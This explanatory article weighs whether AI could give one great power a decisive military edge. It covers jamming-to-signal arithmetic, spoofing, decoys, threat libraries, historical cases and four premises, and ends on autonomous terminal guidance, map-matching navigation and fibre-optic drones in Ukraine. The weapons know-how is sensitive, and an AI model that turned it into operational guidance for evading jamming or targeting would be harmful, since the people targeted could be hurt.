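# Could AI give one great power a decisive military advantage? The arguments from jam-resistant autonomy and optimised electronic warfare

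## How electronic warfare works and where AI enters it

Electronic warfare (EW), which some sources call electromagnetic warfare, is the military use of radio and radar energy to sense, deceive or disrupt an enemy, and to protect one's own signals. *Electronic Warfare*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, traces it to the radio jamming and direction-finding of the two World Wars.

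Some military analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could give one great power enough of an advantage in this contest to defeat another. They say AI would keep drones working when the enemy jams their radio links, help radars and jammers adapt faster than the enemy's, and make cyber operations cheaper and quicker.

### What forces use the spectrum for

Almost every modern weapon system depends on the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies from radio through microwaves and infrared to visible light and beyond. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a short briefing for members of the US Congress, lists the main uses. Troops talk by radio. Microwaves carry radar beams, satellite communications and the data links that let ships, aircraft and headquarters share information about the battle. Infrared sensors find targets. Navigation satellites, such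 as the American GPS, give a receiver its position and the precise time, which many data networks need to stay synchronised.

US doctrine divides EW into three parts. Electronic attack uses energy to degrade or deny the enemy's use of the spectrum. Electronic protection keeps friendly signals usable under attack. IEEE lists methods for this that include spreading a signal across many frequencies, making an antenna insensitive in the direction of the jammer, and limiting the time and power of transmissions. In electronic support, specialists find, identify and catalogue the signals around them.

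In practice the three overlap. A commander uses support to choose which enemy radar to jam, and jamming it protects the aircraft that have to fly past. But anyone who transmits can be found. A powerful jammer is one of the strongest emitters on a battlefield, and enemy listeners can take a bearing on it and direct artillery or missiles at it.

### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

Jamming means sending radio energy that drowns out or confuses a signal the enemy needs. For example, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan set off many roadside bombs by radio. *AI in the aether*, a Brookings paper on AI and military information conflict, mentions that the trigger could be as ordinary as a garage-door opener. American forces responded by putting jammers on their vehicles, so that a bomb's receiver could not pick the trigger signal out of the noise, at least while the vehicle was close by.

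Spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one that the receiver accepts. It is usually harder to notice than jamming, because a jammed receiver stops giving a position while a spoofed one continues to give one. In June 2017, ships in the Black Sea near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported that their GPS receivers placed them at an airport. Outside analysts suspected a Russian spoofing system. A crew would almost certainly notice an error that large, but could miss a shift of a few hundred metres.

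Decoys give the enemy's sensors false targets. When British bombers attacked Hamburg in July 1943, they dropped bundles of metal-coated paper strips, each of which returned a radar echo much like a bomber's. The false echoes filled German radar screens, and the operators could not direct their guns and night fighters properly. Air forces still use such strips, now called chaff. They also use small unpiloted aircraft that produce the radar echo of a much larger one, partly to protect the real aircraft and partly to make defenders switch on their radars and fire expensive missiles.

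### Why distance matters so much

Whether jamming works depends largely on one quantity, the jamming-to-signal ratio: the power of the jamming at a receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. Radio energy spreads out as it travels, so in open air its strength falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters use similar antennas, the ratio is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

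where P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and of the wanted source, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver.

Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer with a fiftieth of the power of the pilot's transmitter. Being ten times closer gives the jammer an advantage of 10 squared, or 100. Its lower power reduces that advantage to 2, so the drone receives twice as much power from the jammer as from the pilot. Satellite navigation is the extreme case because GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer as powerful as the satellite's transmitter and 10 kilometres from the receiver has an advantage of roughly four million to one.

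The ratio needed to break a link depends on the link's design. A simple video link may fail at a ratio of about 1, while a link that spreads its signal over many frequencies can survive jamming many times stronger than the signal. Hills, buildings and antenna direction also affect the result, sometimes more than transmitter power does.

The same arithmetic limits jammers, which need a hundred times the power to have the same effect ten times as far away. More power requires a bigger vehicle and more fuel, and it makes the signal easier to find. Jamming therefore tends to be local, and an army that wants to cover a long front needs many jammers or has to choose what to protect.

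Radar follows a slightly different rule because its signal has to travel to the target and back. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, while jamming from the target aircraft travels only one way and falls with the square. The jammer therefore has the advantage at long range. Halving the distance makes the echo sixteen times stronger but the jamming only four times stronger, so the ratio of jamming to echo drops to a quarter. Once the aircraft is close enough, the radar can detect the echo despite the jamming, which engineers call burn-through. Much of the long competition between radar and jammer designers has been over the distance at which this happens.

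### What a drone loses when the enemy jams it

A remotely piloted drone of the ordinary kind depends on radio in three ways.

The control link carries the pilot's commands to a receiver on the drone. If jamming breaks the link, the drone does what its makers programmed it to do, typically hover, land or fly back to where it started.

The video link carries images from the drone's camera to a receiver beside the pilot. Without it, the drone still responds to commands, but the pilot cannot see where it is going. This may be tolerable for a few seconds over open country, but during the final approach to a moving vehicle it usually causes the drone to miss.

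A drone gets its position from navigation satellites. If it loses their signals, it cannot reliably hold its place or follow a planned route. It can estimate its movement from onboard motion sensors, but small errors add up over the flight. A spoofed drone may fly steadily to the wrong place. Without a position fix, a drone also cannot fly home, which is the fallback just described. A small attack drone that a pilot steers by sight can often do without satellite navigation. A long-range drone on a pre-set route needs it, or some substitute, for most of the flight, though it may not need a control link.

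Geometry explains much of the interest in AI for attack drones. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from an enemy vehicle that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is halfway there, it is equally far from both, and the ratio of jamming power to control-signal power it receives is 1. At 100 metres from the vehicle, the pilot is 99 times further away than the jammer, and the ratio has risen to about 9,800. The control link is therefore most vulnerable to jamming in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it. The video link suffers less from this jammer because its receiver is back with the pilot, but hills and buildings often block it as the drone descends. These problems explain the appeal of terminal guidance, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen.

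Effective jamming creates a dilemma, according to Brookings. It cuts remotely operated weapons off from human control, so the better an army jams, the stronger the technical pressure on its enemy to build weapons that need less control.

### The threat library

EW against radar has relied on automatic equipment for decades. A combat aircraft usually carries a radar warning receiver, which alerts the crew when an enemy radar is searching for or tracking them. It measures features of the arriving signal, such as its frequency, pulse length, pulse interval and the way the beam sweeps, and compares them with a threat library, a stored list of known enemy signals, each with a prepared response. If it finds a match, the cockpit display shows the radar's type and direction, and the aircraft's jammer or chaff dispenser can begin the prepared response. A crew could not do this by hand in time. Brookings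 points out that many such measures are already partly or fully automatic because action and reaction happen so fast.

The slow part happens on the ground. Support units first have to record the enemy's signal. Analysts then work out which radar produced it and what the radar was doing, engineers devise and test a response, and the air force distributes an updated library to its squadrons. This method works well against radars that have been operating for years and whose behaviour is familiar.

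Matching signals to a library of known radars works less well against a signal nobody has recorded. An enemy can keep certain radar settings off the air in peacetime and save them for war. Newer radars also use software to shape their signals, so they can change their behaviour more easily than older ones, whose circuits fixed the signal. If a signal isn't in the library, the warning receiver may report an unknown radar or, worse, match it to the wrong entry. The crew then has a general-purpose response, an unsuitable one or none. Cognitive electronic warfare is an attempt to deal with such signals during the fight, using software that characterises them, chooses a response and learns from the result.

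### Three uses of AI that the debate often merges

"AI in electronic warfare" can refer to at least three kinds of software, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

One kind of AI runs on board a weapon. It may recognise landmarks in a camera image so that a drone can navigate without satellites, or keep a chosen vehicle in view after the control link fails. This is autonomy in the sense that the system carries out a given function without a human controlling it at that moment. It does not by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Onboard software has to run on a small computer with limited battery power, and it depends on what the camera can see, so smoke, darkness, camouflage and decoys can make it fail.

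Software that adapts signals uses the pulses and radio noise it receives to determine what to transmit, on which frequency and when. Programmers train it on recordings or simulations of radars and radios. The most valuable recordings are of an enemy's wartime signals, which programmers are least likely to have.

General-purpose models are the large systems behind commercial chatbots and coding assistants. They write code and find flaws in software, which makes them useful for breaking into networks or defending them. Most run in data centres, far from the front. They are trained mainly on text and code, which commercial companies have in abundance. This is one reason their progress is much more visible to the public than progress in military signal processing.

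A general-purpose model could help engineers write and test the software for a drone or a jammer, which would shorten the time between updates. The Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (2019) also reports that cyberspace operations and electronic warfare are growing more alike as their technical capabilities converge, although the Pentagon's organisation and doctrine still keep them apart. But a model's ability to find software flaws faster than any human does not show that it can recognise a new radar from a few noisy pulses, or that a cheap drone can tell a tank from a wooden decoy.

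None of the three changes how the strength of a received signal depends on transmitter power and distance. Onboard software gets around this constraint by reducing the weapon's need for a signal. Adaptive software is meant to make better use of a transmitter's power, for instance by putting it on the right frequency at the right moment. General-purpose models mostly affect the networks and the pace of engineering.

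### Why great powers worry about losing the spectrum

Electronic warfare (EW) generally plays a larger role in combat against more sophisticated adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service. A force that relies on radar, satellites and data links gives its opponent far more to jam than insurgents with rifles and a few radios do. According to Brookings, Russia's use of EW in eastern Ukraine and Syria served as a warning to NATO.

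Official American concern goes back further. In 2018 the National Defense Strategy Commission's *Providing for the Common Defense*, a bipartisan review ordered by Congress, concluded that the United States "is losing its advantage" in areas that included electronic warfare. The review blamed years of concentration on counter-terrorism and counterinsurgency, along with new methods that rivals had developed for defeating American forces. A second review ordered by Congress, by the Commission on the National Defense Strategy (2024), found that the overall situation had worsened and that US advantages were "eroding in key domains". It drew on the war in Ukraine to recommend that the Army expand its electronic warfare forces, and cited Russian attempts there to jam US satellites.

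The explicit finding that the American lead in EW was shrinking dates from 2018, and the 2024 review supports it in broader terms. The two reviews are not fully independent, since half of the later commissioners had also served on the earlier body, and both reviews argued for larger defence budgets. The 2018 commissioners also relied partly on classified sources, which outsiders cannot check. Their finding is an expert judgement about a decline that had mostly little to do with AI, and it does not establish whether any rival has pulled ahead.

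## What a decisive advantage is, and the argument that AI could provide one

A decisive advantage is a military lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on a rival great power without unacceptable losses. The argument about AI concerns a lead of this size. The two American commissions warned about a smaller change, the loss of a lead in electronic warfare, which can still leave a country far from defeat.

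### The definition and its neighbours

People often use "decisive" for lesser advantages, such as a weapon that only performs better than the enemy's. Suppose that under jamming one army's drones hit 60 per cent of their targets and its enemy's hit 20 per cent. The enemy can still score as many hits by launching three times as many drones.

Winning a battle gives one side control of an area of land, sea or air for a while, but the loser may still have reserves, factories and allies, and may fight on for years.

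A temporary lead lasts for only one countermeasure cycle, the time between the first use of a new capability and the enemy's effective answer to it. After the Hamburg raid of July 1943, German fighter crews changed their tactics within weeks, and within months many of them had a new airborne radar that the British strips hardly affected. A short lead can still be decisive if the leader can end the war before the enemy's answer arrives.

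How big a lead a state needs depends on what it wants to achieve. Driving an army out of a small neighbouring country takes a smaller lead than forcing a great power to change its government. "Acceptable cost" covers losses at the front and everything the rival can do in return, including nuclear retaliation.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes two conditions under which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, could give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The first is an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects, or they might see the danger early and use threats or force to stop the leader's project before it succeeded. The second is that the new capability undermines the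 rival's existing deterrent, above all its credible threat of nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city to do so.

Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to build superintelligence and do not predict that it will meet these conditions. They argue that anyone who believes it will should also expect rivals to consider attacking the project. The conditions are still useful for judging drones and jammers, but the requirement of a sudden leap is hard to meet there, because engineers usually improve such systems in many modest steps, which a rival can watch and imitate.

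Writers on superintelligence use a stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines it as superiority sufficient for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The paper uses "dominance doctrine" for the prediction that whoever first builds superintelligence will reach that position. According to this doctrine, AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences. Eventually it can neutralise every opponent with little or no loss to itself, stop all other AI programmes by force and keep its position permanently. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep control of its own AI, which many of the same experts doubt.

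A decisive advantage in the plainer military sense requires much less. It only has to work against one rival and last until the war is won, and it can cost a lot. So an analyst may reject the dominance doctrine and still think that better drones and jammers could defeat a great power.

### Three historical tests

#### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel's attack on Syrian air defences in Lebanon is the historical case closest to the present argument, because it relied heavily on drones and EW. Syria had placed 19 batteries of Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles in and around the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, Israel sent small drones towards them as decoys. Syrian crews switched on their radars to fire at the decoys, which revealed the batteries' positions. Israeli forces then attacked the batteries, partly with missiles that home in on radar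 signals. They also jammed the radio links that Syrian ground controllers used to direct Syrian fighter aircraft.

By most accounts Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day. Over the next few days it shot down about 80 Syrian aircraft and lost none of its own in air combat. Israel was both better equipped and better prepared, since it had been studying the batteries for a year and many of them had not moved.

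The victory gave Israel control of the air over the battlefield, and Syria accepted a ceasefire on 11 June. But Israel could not make Syria leave Lebanon, even though it had won the air battle about as completely as an air force can, against a country that was not a great power. The Soviet Union replaced much of what Syria had lost, and by early 1983 it had added longer-range missiles with Soviet crews. In 1984 the Lebanese government, under Syrian pressure, cancelled an agreement it had signed with Israel a year earlier. Syrian troops remained in Lebanon until 2005.

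#### The Gulf War, 1991

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. But in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust.

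Aschenbrenner gives the losses as 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks against more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. The tank losses give an exchange ratio (one side's losses divided by the other's in the same fighting) of almost 100 to 1. He also stresses that the ground war took only 100 hours, though it followed 38 days of air attack. Military historians still argue about how much of the result came from technology and how much from the difference in training.

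The coalition achieved its declared aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, with losses and expense its governments could easily bear. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and crushed two uprisings in the spring of 1991. American and allied aircraft patrolled Iraqi skies for the next twelve years, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The coalition had not set out to overthrow Saddam in 1991, so his survival is little guide to the size of its lead. The Gulf War is good evidence that a big enough technological lead can help decide a campaign quickly. It is much weaker evidence about a war with China, Russia or the United States, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power willing to fight for it or rearm it. A United Nations embargo also kept Iraq from buying the means to counter the coalition's technology.

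#### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

Only the atomic monopoly was a lead over a rival great power. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

The atomic bombs helped bring about Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. The American nuclear monopoly then probably made Moscow more cautious in Western Europe, but the United States still did not get its way in most of its disputes with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The Western powers overcame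 the blockade by flying in supplies.

One reason is that the arsenal was small, with only about a dozen bombs in 1947. Another is that the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of American officers, led by the air force general Hubert Harmon, estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States did not have a few hundred bombs until 1950, after its monopoly had ended.

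The United States' nuclear monopoly did not give it a decisive advantage over the Soviet Union, because a lead does not meet the definition if its holder judges the consequences of using it too severe. Some people in the West, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but American leaders held back, partly because they expected a long and terrible war.

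The monopoly met both conditions in *The Manhattan Trap*, since the atomic bomb was a sudden leap and the Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent to undermine. Yet the United States could not dictate terms. The two conditions may be necessary for a decisive advantage, but they do not seem sufficient. The leader also needs enough of the new weapons, and a way to win with them before the rival has them too.

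### The argument in four premises

Few authors set out the whole case for drones, jammers and cyber operations in one place. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises:

1. AI makes these systems work much better against an enemy who resists.
2. Those gains decide campaigns and not only engagements.
3. The rival cannot counter or copy them in time.
4. The advantage holds against a state with nuclear weapons.

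If all of these are true, AI could give one great power a decisive advantage over another, but that conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false.

If premise 1 is false, there is no lead. A drone that finds its target every time on a test range may lose it among smoke and decoys in a war. If premise 2 is false, the leader can win fight after fight and still not get what it went to war for, as Israel found in Lebanon. If premise 3 is false, the lead is real but ends too soon, as the American nuclear monopoly did. If premise 4 is false, the leader may destroy its rival's army and still face the loss of its own cities. It could then impose only terms that the rival would accept rather than fight a nuclear war.

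The argument is demanding because all four premises must be true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If the same person doubts premise 4 because of nuclear weapons and gives it only a 10 per cent chance, the total drops to about 5 per cent.

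The probability of each premise should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, because the premises are connected. For example, an improvement large enough to decide campaigns is probably also harder to counter in time than a small one. Multiplying four guesses as if the premises were independent would therefore make the argument look weaker than it is.

The two conditions in *The Manhattan Trap* overlap with much of this argument. A rapid leap corresponds roughly to premises 1 and 3, and undermining the rival's deterrent is close to premise 4. Premise 2 needs separate attention for drones and jammers, because it is less obvious that an army would win a war by having jam-resistant drones than that a vastly superhuman AI would find some way to win one.

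Even if the argument is wrong, these weapons could still be important. They could decide a limited war over an island or a border province, or force a rival to spend heavily on defences, without giving anyone a decisive advantage over a great power. AI might also shift the balance of power in other ways, such as by speeding up economic growth.

### Arguments from present drones and jammers

Some people who argue parts of this case start from the drones, jammers and command software that armies use now, mostly in Ukraine. Others start from AI that would far exceed human ability, and expect it to lead to new weapons. The two arguments need separate evidence, because a successful jam-resistant drone is no sign that superintelligence is near, and the arrival of superintelligence would not prove that the drones now in service can win a campaign.

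David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Isaac Flanagan are among those who base their case on the war in Ukraine. In *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, they write that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Today a staff prepares options, a commander chooses one, and subordinates pass the orders to drone pilots. Petraeus and Flanagan expect formations of autonomous air, ground and sea systems to skip most of these steps and to keep attacking when jamming cuts their links. Such a force could exploit openings that close before a slower enemy can react.

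Petraeus and Flanagan would keep human approval, but they want commanders to give much of it in advance by fixing the permitted targets, the area, the time limits and the conditions for calling off an attack. For example, a commander might let the machines strike armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would still make decisions about escalation.

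Their central claim is a forecast, because by their count only thousands of drones can find and strike a target without continuous human control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled. They describe an attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, reportedly the first offensive operation an army carried out entirely with unmanned systems. Human pilots in separate places still steered the machines and coordinated them by watching shared video.

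Petraeus and Flanagan also think that the size of a drone fleet matters less than the ideas about how to use it. They argue that the winner will be whoever first works out how to command autonomous formations and then rebuilds its training and organisation to match. This argument supports premise 2 more than premise 1. They fear that the United States will be the loser. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. They expect China and Russia to press ahead too, so they are not predicting a lasting American lead. They barely address premise 4, except to warn that autonomous forces on both sides could escalate a fight within minutes without any commander intending it.

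The two men repeated the point about ideas in a later article on the Pentagon's request for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. According to a summary of that article, Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026), less than 2 per cent of the money would go to doctrine and integration, and they asked Congress to reserve at least 5 per cent for doctrine, training and force design. Petraeus is also a partner at the investment firm KKR (The Forum with Becky Quick, *Inside the Future of Warfare with General David H. Petraeus*), so he may have a commercial interest in how governments spend on defence, although he advises spending a smaller share of the money on hardware than the Pentagon plans to.

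Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande compare being first to build orchestration software with being first to build a nuclear weapon, which in their view gave its owner the strategic advantage for a generation. They make the comparison in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Orchestration software fuses sensor data and assigns tasks across many drones and weapons. A single small attack drone can now take three to six people to operate, counting the pilot, the engineer who prepares the explosive and the commander who approves the strike. Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to use drones in much larger numbers.

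The comparison has two problems. First, the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and although the United States stayed ahead in numbers for much longer, that lead did not allow it to impose its will on the Soviet Union. The second problem comes from the CSIS paper itself, in which Bondar and Mande describe orchestration software as something Ukraine and Russia already use. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers, and Russian theorists have called it a clear Ukrainian advantage. The comparison implies that Ukraine should by now be dictating terms, but it is not, and Russia is building its own equivalent.

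Bondar and Mande answer that truly autonomous warfare needs both orchestration software and full autonomy on board each drone, and that nobody has yet fielded full onboard autonomy. If so, the decisive system is still in the future, and the war in Ukraine cannot yet confirm their comparison. CSIS paid for the paper from its general funds and reports no direct sponsor. Bondar and Mande want the military to own the software and private companies to build it, with the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group leading the effort. That group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

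A third use of "decisive" comes from specialists in electronic warfare (EW). National Defense University's *Electromagnetic Warfare* (2025), a study from the Pentagon's own university, calls EW "a decisive warfighting capability". It argues that without control of the spectrum, precision weapons fail, the services cannot fight together and deterrence weakens. That makes EW necessary for winning, as fuel is, but it may not be enough. The university's summary traces the American shortfall to divided authority, outdated export controls, rigid purchasing rules and too little input from the people who fight. Most of these are organisational failures that AI would not fix. The study also proposes a new office with central authority and budget oversight, which is an institutional reason to stress how much EW matters.

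Chinese military writers also hope for a large lead. The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentization" for building AI into its weapons, command and logistics. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the military's National University of Defense Technology, wrote in August 2025 that the aim is to create "a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries". The translation comes from *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

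The lead that Aschenbrenner thinks the coalition had over Iraq is roughly a generational gap. Chinese and Taiwanese writers more often use that phrase for the United States' lead over China. Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, see AI as China's chance to narrow that gap but judge that China cannot catch up in military AI in the short term. Chinese hopes of overtaking the United States predate Fu's article. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that Chinese theorists were writing of "leapfrog development" before their military had formally defined intelligentization.

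Fu works for the military and published the article on a Communist Party website, in praise of the party's contributions to building a world-class army, so it is better evidence of official ambition than of what Chinese engineers can do. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025 and caution that such writing may not match what the military does. They also found little discussion of the risk of escalation, which is one of the main difficulties with premise 4.

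### The argument from superhuman AI

Aschenbrenner's argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* depends mostly on technology that hasn't been invented yet. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each far more capable than the best human, working on military technology around the clock. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He mentions drone swarms and superhuman hacking, but thinks that inventions nobody can yet picture would matter more.

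The length of lead a country needs depends on this rate of progress. If a century of progress happens in a decade, each year brings ten years' worth of ordinary progress. A country would then need to be two or three years ahead to match the 20-to-30-year lead that Aschenbrenner says the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. This fits his own estimate that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

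Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of months could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. He needs that condition because, at ten times the ordinary pace, three months would bring only two and a half years of progress, and a lead of that size has rarely been decisive between great powers. For three months to bring 20 years of progress, the pace would have to be 80 times the ordinary one. Alternatively, the first superintelligent systems would have to be able to win before anyone had built many new weapons. He suggests that they might, for example by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking.

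On this view, superintelligence would make all four premises true: it would improve the weapons, win the campaign, advance too fast for the rival to respond and, Aschenbrenner claims, find and disable the rival's nuclear forces. The argument is therefore simpler than the one from present drones, but more of it depends on a single forecast. If progress turned out to be gradual, or if a rival stole the technology, as he fears China could, most of the argument would fail.

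His record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's dated predictions, Dubach finds him more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. After leaving OpenAI he founded Situational Awareness LP, an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to course notes from Aalborg University. The fund stands to gain if investors come to share his expectations about AI, whether or not he is right about the military consequences.

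## Drones that keep working when their radio links are jammed

The argument from present drones begins with premise 1, that AI makes these systems work much better against an enemy who resists. Drones offer the best evidence for this premise because Russia and Ukraine have jammed each other's drones for years, and both have responded by turning to onboard software. Most of the evidence concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are cheap attack drones that a pilot steers using video from a camera in the nose.

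### Five functions that software can take over

The phrase "AI drone" covers at least five functions, and they deal with different kinds of jamming.

| Function | What the software does | Jamming it defeats | Jamming that still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a target | Steers the drone to a target that a pilot has marked | Jamming of the control and video links after the lock | Jamming of either link before the lock |
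| Navigating without satellites | Works out the drone's position from camera images | Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation | Jamming of the control and video links |
| Recognising targets | Picks out and labels vehicles, guns or people in the picture | None by itself | All kinds |
| Selecting targets | Decides which recognised object to attack | Jamming of the control and video links throughout the flight | Jamming of satellite navigation, unless the drone can do without it |
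| Coordinating a group | Divides targets and routes among several drones | None by itself | Jamming of the messages between drones |

Terminal guidance, which soldiers usually call target lock, keeps a drone on a target that has already been chosen. It is the simplest and most common of the five. The pilot needs the radio to find the target, so an enemy who breaks the link before the drone locks on still defeats it.

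Navigation without satellites can be enough to hit a fixed target such as an oil refinery, because planners can give the drone the target's position before launch and it needs no further instructions. A tank may have moved since its position was recorded, so a person or a program has to look at the camera picture. Far behind the front, an army cannot steer drones onto moving targets without a satellite network such as Starlink or a chain of relay stations. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, gives this as the reason Russia is working towards drones that select their own targets.

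A drone that selects its own targets and carries no radio also gives no warning to troops who listen for radio signals from approaching drones.

A group of drones that shares out targets in flight has to exchange additional radio messages, which the enemy can also jam. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, found only small-scale experiments with such swarms in Ukraine.

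### How camera images replace a lost link

In image tracking, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores that patch of the image and searches each new frame for the same pattern, many times a second. If the pattern moves left, the drone turns left. The vehicle looks bigger as the drone approaches, and its apparent shape changes as the vehicle turns, so better systems use a neural network trained on combat footage to keep updating its outline.

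NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such system, which its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. An employee of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, drove a car across the field. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car. In this model, the onboard computer takes over for about the last 500 metres.

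The distance at which a pilot can lock on matters because, according to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work out to 200 or 300 metres, and also run larger stations that jam wide areas. Ukrainian software could at first recognise targets from about 300 metres. By 2025 the average distance in combat was 1 kilometre, with 2 kilometres possible in good conditions.

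If the pilot is again 10 kilometres from a vehicle that carries an equally powerful jammer, a drone 300 metres from the vehicle receives about 1,000 times as much power from the jammer as from the pilot. The ratio is 81 at 1 kilometre and 16 at 2 kilometres. A link that spreads its signal over many frequencies may survive these lower ratios long enough for the pilot to lock on. The enemy can respond with a stronger jammer, but it would need about thirteen times the power to produce the same ratio at 1 kilometre as the original jammer did at 300 metres.

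Radio links can also fail or lag without jamming. Hills and buildings block them, and CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds between pilot and drone. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers roughly 30 to 40 metres in that time. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a longer-range drone that sometimes loses its Starlink connection in steep dives because its antenna no longer points at the satellite. Terminal guidance helps in all of these cases, so part of its benefit is unrelated to electronic warfare.

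Map matching replaces satellite navigation. Before the flight, planners load the drone with pictures of the ground along its route. In flight, the drone's camera photographs the ground, and software finds the best match in the stored pictures. Each match gives the drone's position and corrects the error that its motion sensors have built up since the previous match. An enemy cannot easily spoof this method, because that would require changing how the ground looks.

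Molfar Intelligence Institute traces the method of navigating by matching camera views against a map to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s, but small, cheap computers can now do the work. According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-range drones rely on it to cross a belt of Russian jammers some 60 kilometres wide along the border. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons company Fire Point, says her firm uses the method for the final correction before impact, but she would not say it significantly changes how armies use drones.

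### The fibre-optic alternative

A pilot can also avoid jamming without any AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread behind it, and the pilot's commands and the camera picture travel along the thread as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The picture stays clear behind hills and down to the ground, where radio video usually breaks up. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

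A fibre-optic drone has to carry its whole spool. Enough fibre for 10 kilometres typically weighs a kilogram or more, which leaves less weight for the explosive or the battery. Most of these drones therefore reach only about 10 to 20 kilometres, though both armies have flown some much further. The fibre can catch on branches, power lines or rubble, or snap when the drone turns sharply, and the enemy may be able to follow it back towards the pilot. A guidance module, by contrast, is usually smaller than a bar of soap. The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs $50 to $100.

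Drones guided by cable also need a skilled pilot for the whole flight. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

How much an army gains from AI terminal guidance depends on its alternatives. If the only alternative were a radio drone that the enemy jams, the gain would be the full difference between the two. An army with plenty of fibre-optic cable for its drones loses much less by lacking the software, at least close to the front. The software should matter most beyond the reach of a cable and where skilled pilots are scarce.

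### How much more often the drones hit

The main estimate, from Bondar's 2025 study for CSIS, is that around 10 to 20 per cent of drone attacks succeed without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. Bondar based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed with the figures.

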